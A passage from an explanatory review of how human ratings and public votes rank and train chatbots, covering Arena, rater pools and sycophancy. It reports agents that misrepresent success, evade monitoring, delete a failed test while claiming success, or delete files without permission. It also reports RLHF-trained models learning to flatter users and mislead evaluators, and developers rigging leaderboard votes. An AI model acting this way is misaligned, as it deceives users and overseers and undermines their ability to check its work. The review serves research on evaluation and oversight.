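Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings seemed more emotionally aware than those trained on conservatives'. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points, averaged over seven models. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, we can't tell whether men would have liked the model trained on women's ratings any less.

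Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing this with the PRISM data, although they selected models instead of training them. They took the model that a random sample of people rated highest on average, then checked how the rest of the population had rated it. The US population got worse results when only American men chose than when a representative sample did. When 100 White Americans chose, the population as a whole did slightly better than with a representative 100, but non-White people did worse. No model would be the favourite of more than 45% of Americans when shown beside three others, compared with 25% by chance.

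*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want a model trained on their own ratings. The researchers brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One version was trained on everybody's PRISM ratings. Another was trained on the same ratings but also adjusted to each person. A third had a description of the user in its instructions, and the fourth had no extra training.

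| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, adjusted to each person | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| No extra training | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings. After a full conversation, participants rated the individually adjusted version an average of only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. This is evidence against the strongest form of the third explanation, in which people want such different things that a shared model serves few of them well.

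All 530 participants had contributed to the pooled ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would suit people outside the pool. The pooled version's advantage also shrank a lot once the researchers adjusted for answer length, so people from many countries may like the same model partly because they all like longer answers.

A model can also fit some groups better than others after the same amount of training. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups. The fit improved more for some groups than for others, and the models' tendency to agree with the user changed differently across groups.

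### Experts and everyone else

Every conversation in the 350-conversation part of DICES also has a label from one of Google's safety experts. The expert disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations. The expert rated 30% of conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and 4% safe when the majority rated them unsafe.

Such a one-sided split suggests that the crowd and the experts drew the line in different places, rather than making random mistakes. A majority vote counts a conversation as unsafe only if more than half the raters object, even though many people may see a danger that most miss. If Google had counted a conversation as unsafe when, say, 30% of raters objected, the crowd would have caught more of what the experts caught, but probably with more false alarms. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels show what the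 policy forbids, which isn't necessarily what harms people.

The labels also don't show how well experts agree. One expert labelled each conversation and five others verified the label, and people who see a colleague's answer first are more likely to accept it. When OpenAI's researchers compared summaries, they found that expertise doesn't guarantee agreement.

The kind of expertise a rater has also matters. *DisaBench* describes a chatbot that told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another chatbot gave a full list of what could go wrong outside to a user who was afraid to leave the house. A rater could easily mark the second answer as helpful, because it does exactly what the user asked. According to Kim and colleagues, the fifth rater, who was an expert in testing models but had no experience of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose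 own experience matched the topic.

For helpfulness, a bigger worry is that raters can't check answers that go beyond their knowledge. Petrova and colleagues asked people which model had won overall and which had done better on the task, with ties allowed. People aged 18 to 34 called a tie on the task in 32% of comparisons but an overall tie in only 9.7%. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they picked a winner without seeing any difference in how well the models did the task. For people over 55, the figure is at least 26%. They may have had good reasons, such as a clearer explanation. But if one answer contained an error they missed, the overall vote would have depended on style.

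Petrova and colleagues also cite earlier findings that human raters under-report factual errors and favour assertive answers. The top model in their ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came only 13th on HELM, a set of technical tests, although the two rankings cover different models and tasks.

More votes can't fix errors that most raters are unable to see. Suppose a chatbot offers two proofs of a research-level theorem, one correct and one confidently wrong. If 5% of raters can check them and the other 95% choose the confident one 60% of the time, the correct proof gets

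$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.43$$

of the votes. It loses however many people vote, and a second pool of non-experts would reproduce the result. Today's models do research-level work, so this problem affects more of their answers than it did in 2022.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Paid raters can also have a language model do the rating for them. *PRISM-X* gives some idea of how this would affect the results, because Kirk and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which GPT-4o played each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details and their descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave, then ranked the four versions of Llama from the transcripts of that person's conversations.

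The simulated raters' overall scores for the four versions correlated with the real participants' at 0.99, although the top two swapped places. But GPT-4o picked the same favourite as the person it was imitating only 40% of the time, and 32% when it also had to hold the conversations itself. Guessing would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

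A pool full of raters who answer with a chatbot could therefore produce a believable leaderboard while losing most of the information about what individuals want. It would also make groups look more alike than they are. If 30% of the raters in two pools give the same chatbot's answers, a true 10-point difference between the pools shrinks to 7 points. Replication across pools is weaker evidence when raters in both may be using the same model.

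Common quality checks weren't designed to catch raters who use chatbots to do their work. Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect one-word messages, repeated text and other signs of low effort, and removed less than 1.6% of participants. A message written by a chatbot would probably look like excellent effort. The DICES researchers looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast, but someone who pastes text back and forth may take as long as an honest rater. The PRISM researchers discouraged participants from using language models to write their survey answers, but this relies on participants being honest.

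Showing the same answers in a different order may work better, because an answer's position on the screen influenced GPT-4o much more than it influenced people. A newer model might not have this weakness. Supervised sessions would be slower and more expensive, but even a few hundred would give a clean sample to compare with the online ratings.

### What would settle it

A decisive replication would give several pools of raters the same prompts and answers, so that differences in topic couldn't explain the results. The pools should include paid crowdworkers, a representative sample of the public, regular users and specialists in the subjects covered, and some sessions should be supervised. The models should be close in quality. The answers should differ in values as well as style, and some should contain errors that the specialists have confirmed.

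Researchers would then need to separate real differences between pools from noise. They could split each pool in half at random and calculate

$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the model scores from half of pool A and half of pool B, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the correlations between the two halves of the same pool. If the pools correlate at 0.80, and their own halves at 0.90 and 0.85, the corrected figure is about 0.91. Most of the apparent disagreement would then be noise. A corrected figure of 0.6 would mean that the ranking really depends on who does the rating.

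The last step is to train a separate model on each pool's ratings, starting from the same base model, and have new members of every pool compare the models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. If crowdworkers and specialists both prefer the model trained on specialists' ratings, the specialists gave better ratings. If each pool prefers the model trained on its own ratings, the pools want different things. Detecting a gap of five percentage points between two pools, such as 55% against 50%, would take about 1,600 independent votes from each. Petrova and colleagues collected several times that many comparisons in total, so a study of this size is feasible.

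## Can public votes rank chatbots without being gamed?

Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, takes votes from anyone who visits its website. A visitor types a message, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before taking its present name. By early 2026, it had collected over 5 million votes.

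If averaging can make human ratings trustworthy, it should work for public votes on chatbots. Voters ask their own questions, so they know what they meant. Their questions are also far more varied than those on a fixed test. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that tests with a single right answer don't show how well a model handles questions without one.

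In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, also had experts judge a sample of the answers that users had voted on. The experts agreed with the users 72 to 83% of the time and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but the check compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, and in such pairs one answer is often plainly better.

### How votes become a ranking

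Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, but puts the ratings $R$ on the scale used in chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

At first the site also used the chess method of updating both players' ratings after every game. That suits people, whose skill changes over time, but a model with fixed weights stays the same, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. Arena therefore switched to fitting all the recorded votes at once.

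The fitted ratings can be used to compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A leads by $400 \log_{10} 1.5 \approx 70$ points. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A should lead C by about 141 points and win 69% of the votes between them.

Leads at the top of the leaderboard are often much smaller than that. The last column below shows how many direct votes it takes before a lead equals two standard errors, leaving out ties:

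| Lead in points | Share of votes won | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,800 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 780 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Even with 4,800 votes, a researcher would detect a true 10-point lead only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 votes. If Arena never pairs the two models and compares them through their results against other models, each model needs roughly twice as many votes as the table gives.

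Arena can collect that many votes. But a 10-point lead is also small compared with the errors that voters share. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but 3% of voters always pick A because it uses more headings, while the rest split evenly. A then wins $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.5 = 51.5\%$ of the votes, a lead of just over 10 points.

### Length, formatting and a confident tone

The 2022 experiment in which longer replies did especially well side by side should worry anyone who relies on Arena, because its voters always see two answers side by side. Arena's researchers estimated the size of the problem in *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024). They added four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

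$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' strengths. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 300 and 200 tokens give $100/500 = 0.2$. The researchers then scaled each feature by its standard deviation and fitted the models' strengths and the features' effects together. This method, which Arena calls style control, estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and format.

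Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the other three was above 0.031. So between two equally strong models, the one whose answers are longer by one standard deviation should win about 56% of the votes. That equals a 43-point lead, more than four times the 10-point lead in the example above.

The correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models of the time, and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

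Style control probably gets closer to what most users want, but it can overcorrect. A longer answer may contain an extra step that the user needed, and the regression can't separate votes for that step from votes for length. To separate them, researchers would have to let voters choose between versions of the same answer that differ in length but contain the same facts. Style control also corrects only for the features that researchers thought to include. A developer who can no longer gain points from long answers might turn to emojis or cheerfulness, and Arena has since tried a version that controls for those too.

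A confident tone is harder to measure than the number of headings, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied its effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had models write answers in a more or less assertive tone and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Judged against the researchers' own annotations, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the more assertive answers. Factual accuracy also counted for too little in the overall quality scores.

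Voters' taste for confident answers is a worse problem for a leaderboard than their taste for long ones. A longer answer may give voters the detail they want, but nobody who asks about a drug's dosage wants to be misled by a confident mistake. Asking voters to mark errors wouldn't solve this, because tone also affects which errors people notice.

In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. This is a better remedy than adjusting for tone, as long as the fact-checking is more accurate than the voters. Arena's change is also an admission that votes alone don't adequately measure answers that people can't easily check.

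Surge AI criticizes Arena more harshly, complaining of "two-second votes" and of researchers who spend months tuning how often their models use emojis. Its own leaderboard, Antidote, uses experts who read the answers carefully. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and expert ratings have problems too, as OpenAI's researchers showed when they disagreed over summaries. But careful reading should help most with long answers that contain mistakes, which is where Arena is weakest.

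### Testing many versions and publishing one

Before a release, a developer can enter several unnamed versions of a model in Arena, see how voters like them, and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they say they were testing a Cohere model when they noticed that Arena was showing it to voters less often than proprietary models. They asked the organisers why in November 2024, and learned in those discussions that some companies were privately testing multiple versions.

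Part of what a developer gains this way is luck. With 3,000 votes, a model's rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions will therefore be rated about 14 points too high on average, just as the best-rated of 100 answers looks better than it is. Arena's *Our response* gives a similar figure, around 11 points, and adds that the effect fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a gain of over 100 points, but Arena objects that they chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The size of such a simulated gain does depend on that choice.

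The two sides also disagree about a small experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. Arena's reply lists the scores as 1069 (±27) and 1054 (about ±20). The 15-point gap is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that Arena treated the copies differently. But chance variation of this size gives developers a reason to want several tries.

The remaining gain comes from real differences in what voters like, so new votes don't remove it. Suppose 27 versions differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the winner will appear about 42 points above the average version, and about 38 of those points will last. Arena argues that any sizeable lasting gain must come from a better model, but that follows only if votes measure quality. If the versions differ mainly in length or charm, the developer has used 27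 tests to find the longest or most charming one. The fourth explanation then applies, even though every vote is honest and the statistics are correct.

Arena promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 votes came in after release. A developer with exactly 10 equal versions would avoid the label, although after 2,000 votes each, the luckiest version's score would be about 12 points too high on average. Discarding all votes from before the release would be simpler and would remove the luck completely, but not the lasting part of the advantage from testing several versions.

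Singh and colleagues also worry that Arena's data is shared unequally. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had together received about 30%. Arena replies that it shows the best models more often to improve the user experience, and that large companies often have several of them. This may well explain the unequal shares, but a company could still use the extra data to learn what voters like.

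Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of such data to test how much it helps. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. As Arena points out, a language model judges that benchmark, so the experiment can't show how many votes the training would have won. It is better evidence that training on the kinds of questions found on Arena helps a model answer them.

Some of the other complaints look weaker. The paper counted 8.8% of the leaderboard as open-source models, while Arena counted 40.9% because it included open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

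Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Every major lab uses the leaderboard, so some of Arena's paying customers are probably companies it ranks. This doesn't show that Arena favours them, but it makes published rules and open data more important.

### Llama 4's second place

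Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it second. The version people could download was different. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human preferences. Arena also published over 2,000 of the ranked model's conversations, and many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. When Arena added the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

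The votes for the experimental version were real, and voters may have had sensible reasons to like it. The episode shows that tuning a model for preference can raise its rank by about 30 places, a bigger difference than few buyers comparing models would expect between two versions of the same model. It doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at answering questions, since nobody outside Meta could run both versions on the same private tasks.

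Requiring companies to give users the same version that was ranked prevents this trick. A company could still tune that version for votes, though. Users would then get the chatty model, and the ranking would accurately measure what voters prefer.

### Fake votes

Cheaters can also vote for their own model. Arena hides the models' names, but this protects the ranking only if voters can't recognise the models from their answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on many answers from each model. It identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In simulations, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change a model's place in the ranking.

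The arithmetic makes this plausible. Take a model that has won half of 10,000 votes. To gain 10 points it needs to win 51.4%, and $x$ extra wins will achieve this when

$$\frac{5{,}000 + x}{10{,}000 + x} = 0.514$$

which gives about 300. Finding the chance to cast them is harder. If the model appears in only 1% of battles, the cheater has to start about 30,000 of them.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cheater can raise a model's ranking by voting on matchups between other models. This works because all the ratings depend on each other. If the cheater's model is just behind a rival, the cheater can vote against the rival whenever it appears. The cheater can also vote for models that their own model has beaten, which makes those wins count for more. In simulations on historical data, Min and colleagues used this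 method to improve models' rankings with only hundreds of new votes.

Some bad votes are careless rather than dishonest. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) finds that a model's rank can change by up to five places if 10% of votes come from people who don't care or who vote maliciously. Random votes mainly shrink the gaps between models, whereas votes that favour one model distort the ranking more.

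Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with its developers on further defences, including logins and CAPTCHAs, and concluded that these would make an attack substantially more expensive. Whether that deters attackers depends on how much a higher rank is worth to them. Some people would pay a fair amount, because a good position helps to sell a model and prediction markets have taken bets on which company will top the leaderboard.

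Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ too much from everyone else's. A careful cheater can avoid detection by voting honestly most of the time, but this slows the attack. Honest voters with unusual tastes may also look like cheaters, so a strict filter would remove some of the real disagreement that the pluralists want to keep. The simulations show that rigging is possible, but they don't measure how often it has happened.

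### When two votes decide first place

Rankings can also be fragile when the votes are honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes whose removal would affect a ranking most. In a dataset of over 57,000 Arena votes, removing two changed which model came first. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared answers to carefully written questions, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes.

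Deleting two votes out of 57,000 could change first place because the models that swapped, two previews of GPT-4 Turbo, were almost tied. A lead that is just statistically significant is much harder to remove. If A beats B by 10 points over 4,800 direct votes, the count is about 2,469 to 2,331, and somebody would have to delete nearly 140 of A's wins, almost 3% of the votes, to erase the lead. When deleting two votes changes first place, the votes never established which model was better, and Arena publishes confidence intervals that show such ties.

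Individual votes can still have more influence than you might expect. The rating model already predicts that a strong chatbot will beat a weak one, so a vote confirming this hardly changes the ratings, whereas a surprise defeat lowers the favourite's rating much more. One vote from a confused voter can therefore count for more than dozens of predictable ones. It makes sense to treat models with overlapping intervals as tied and to ignore announcements about which of them is first.

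### Ranking agents by what happens

People increasingly use chatbots as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A vote on two finished answers is a poor test of that work, so Arena launched Agent Arena in June 2026, which randomly assigns a model to each session and measures how the session goes (Arena, 2026).

It began with five signals:

- whether the user finally marks the task as a success or failure
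- whether their messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether they accept the agent's fix after correcting it
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average model. Ignoring the extra weight that Arena gives to recent sessions, this is roughly

$$\hat\tau_m = \bar Y_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \bar Y_k$$

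where $\bar Y_m$ is the average outcome for model $m$, and $M$ is the number of models. If three models succeed on 70, 60 and 50% of tasks, their scores are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Because chance decides which model a user gets, differences in users or topics shouldn't favour one model systematically, which was a weakness of the comparisons between groups in PRISM.

Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of missing verdicts. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and every satisfied user presses "approve". After the first agent's failures, half the users press "disapprove" and half leave without pressing anything. After the second agent's failures, they all press "disapprove". If Arena counts only tasks with a verdict, the first agent's measured success rate is $60/80 = 75\%$, against 60% for the second.

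Missing results have already distorted another agent leaderboard. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on an airline customer-service test. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the leaderboard recorded about half of the general agent's attempts as failures. When Liu graded those attempts under the test's own rule, the gap closed. Publishing the share of each model's tasks that were graded would make such errors easier to spot.

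Combining the signals is a separate problem. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, based on over a million sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1,346, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. Fable's large overall lead must come from the index's other signals, which cover praise, steerability and reliability with commands. At the settings Arena ranked, a typical task costs $33.11 with Fable and $8.60 with Opus, so someone who wants finished code at a reasonable price could sensibly choose a lower-ranked model.

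### What users can't see

Approval and praise still depend on what the user notices. An agent that claims to have tested its code may get a thumbs-up whether or not it ran the tests. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete, and found it less common than leaving one part of a request unfinished.

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run. The index improves on votes because it covers behaviour that would change most users' minds if they knew about it.

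*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests.

Rare failures take a lot of data to measure. If Arena's 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A model that misrepresents its success in 2% of them would do so about 67 times, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5%. That is precise enough to distinguish this model from one with a 3% rate, but not from one with a 2.3% rate. Small differences on the Alignment Index therefore deserve the same caution as small differences in votes.

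Arena has also started to test directly how models respond to dangerous requests. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a preview that Arena published on 3 December. Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 requests from real conversations for help with tasks such as fraud and cyberattacks. Each model tried every request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had helped. The tested models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

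Over five attempts, the models complied with an average of 28.8% of the requests at least once. If every request had an independent 15% chance each time, the figure would be $1 - 0.85^5 = 56\%$. So the models gave in repeatedly to some requests and consistently refused others, which makes the weak spots easier for a developer to find. According to 凤凰网, in 29.5% of cases a model took some action before refusing, which someone reading only its final message could miss.

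With this preview, Arena has moved from public votes to automatic grading, so it inherits the problems of LLM judges. Arena found that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Developers may also learn which behaviour the graders look for. An agent might then learn to stop making false claims, which would be an improvement, or learn to word them so that the grader misses them, which would make it more dangerous than before. People would have to inspect some of the sessions that the grader passes to find out which has happened.

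### Testing whether the ranking predicts anything useful

Arena's votes very likely still predict which of two answers a new voter will prefer, and a 100-point lead over a broad range of questions is hard to explain by luck alone. The votes are weaker evidence of accuracy, and a 10-point lead is almost useless to a buyer. We don't know how well Arena's rankings predict a model's performance when people use it for their own work, which is what most leaderboard readers care about.

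Agent Arena's random assignment makes this fairly easy to test. Researchers could choose pairs of models that the raw votes, the style-controlled votes and the newer indexes rank differently, and record each ranking's prediction. They would then randomly assign users to one model of each pair for a month. Afterwards, specialists who didn't know which model had done the work would inspect a random sample of tasks, including tasks where the user never pressed a button. They would check whether the result was correct, whether the agent had done anything without permission, and how much work the user had to redo.

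If one model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the other on 62%, the researchers would need to inspect about 9,300 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agent Arena handled 160,480 tasks in one week, so there are enough tasks, but paying specialists to inspect thousands of them would be expensive. Starting with larger gaps would be cheaper, since a comparison of 60% against 70% would need only about 360 tasks per model.

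## What happens when models are trained on human ratings?

According to the fourth explanation, training an assistant on people's ratings should make it more helpful at first, but later make it seem more helpful than it is. There is now evidence on both parts of this prediction.

### Gains outside the rater pool

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes an early success. Workers preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A second group of workers, who supplied none of the training data, preferred the trained models about as often. So the models had learned more than the quirks of the people who rated them, although both groups came through the same hiring companies and may have been similar.

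Some of the gains were in truthfulness rather than in how much people liked the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These gains can't be attributed to ratings alone, because OpenAI also trained the models on answers people had written.

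Ordinary users also responded well, with higher retention at Chai and higher engagement at Meta, although people can keep using a chatbot that is bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It then explained the problem briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

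OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

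Changes that pass separate tests can still fail when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and three changes each add 0.15 points to the flattering answer. The candid answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points, and training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it didn't require new models to pass a test for sycophancy. Given the good results, OpenAI released the model despite the testers' misgivings.

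Better sampling of users wouldn't have helped much. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real users, and the people in the trial apparently did like the model, so a larger trial would probably have produced the same result with less uncertainty. The fourth explanation predicts this, but the episode is not a clean test of it. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for sycophancy before and after, so we don't know how much of the change came from the ratings.

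OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback when it noticed the problem. The difference may be time, since OpenAI initially blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A person may enjoy one flattering answer but be put off by the tenth. Similarly, ConvAI2's paid workers didn't talk to the winning bot long enough to tire of its repetition.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let users choose between personalities, and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would block a release over problems with deception or personality even when its metrics looked good, and that it might let volunteers try new versions early. The sycophancy test is probably the most useful change. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would probably discourage only the flattery that comes to annoy people.

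Testers' misgivings are hard to act on. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. It also notes that models often seem odd and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. To know how seriously to take such a warning, OpenAI would need to record how often its testers had similar misgivings about models that turned out fine.

### People rate agreement highly

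The GPT-4o episode raises the question of whether people give better ratings to answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already found signs of this in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where the workers were themselves the users and were more likely to choose a reply that matched their own views.

The best experiments are more recent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was apparently 48 percentage points higher. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong,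 but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

That 51% compares with 0% for humans only because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had voted against the poster. A second group of people would have sided with some of those posters, but it would be surprising if they had done so half the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to be sycophantic about as often as commercial models are, and the other to avoid sycophancy.

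| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Neither a warm, human style nor telling participants that the reply came from a person made a significant difference to these effects. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper, which covers the first and third experiments, participants in both rated the quality of the sycophantic version's answers about 9% higher.

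A nine per cent gap would be a strong training signal. In the real-conflict experiment, the gap was 0.46 points on a 7-point scale, and the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random rating of the sycophantic version would be higher than a random rating of the other about 59% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 63 points on Arena's scale. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score responses much higher when they take the user's side.

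The experiment with real conflicts can't show that participants were wrong to feel more justified, because nobody heard from the other person. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels partly avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them, and the effects were larger there. All the outcomes are also intentions that people reported on the same day.

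Users' ratings of answers to their own questions are therefore less reliable when they want advice about a quarrel, because they are the ones being flattered. An outsider who reads the same conversation may be a better judge. A developer could collect both ratings and look for answers that users rate much higher than outsiders do.

### Approval without accuracy

Training on ratings may also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to find, which is more worrying than flattery because flattery is fairly visible. In one part of their work, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could mislead people when told to deceive them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this could happen without the model being told to deceive.

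They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, in three ways:

- For one question-answering model, the reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments.
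- For another, it had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest of the available tests, and 0 otherwise. This imitated the human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who were experienced programmers. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and the programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more when they were right, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

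| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

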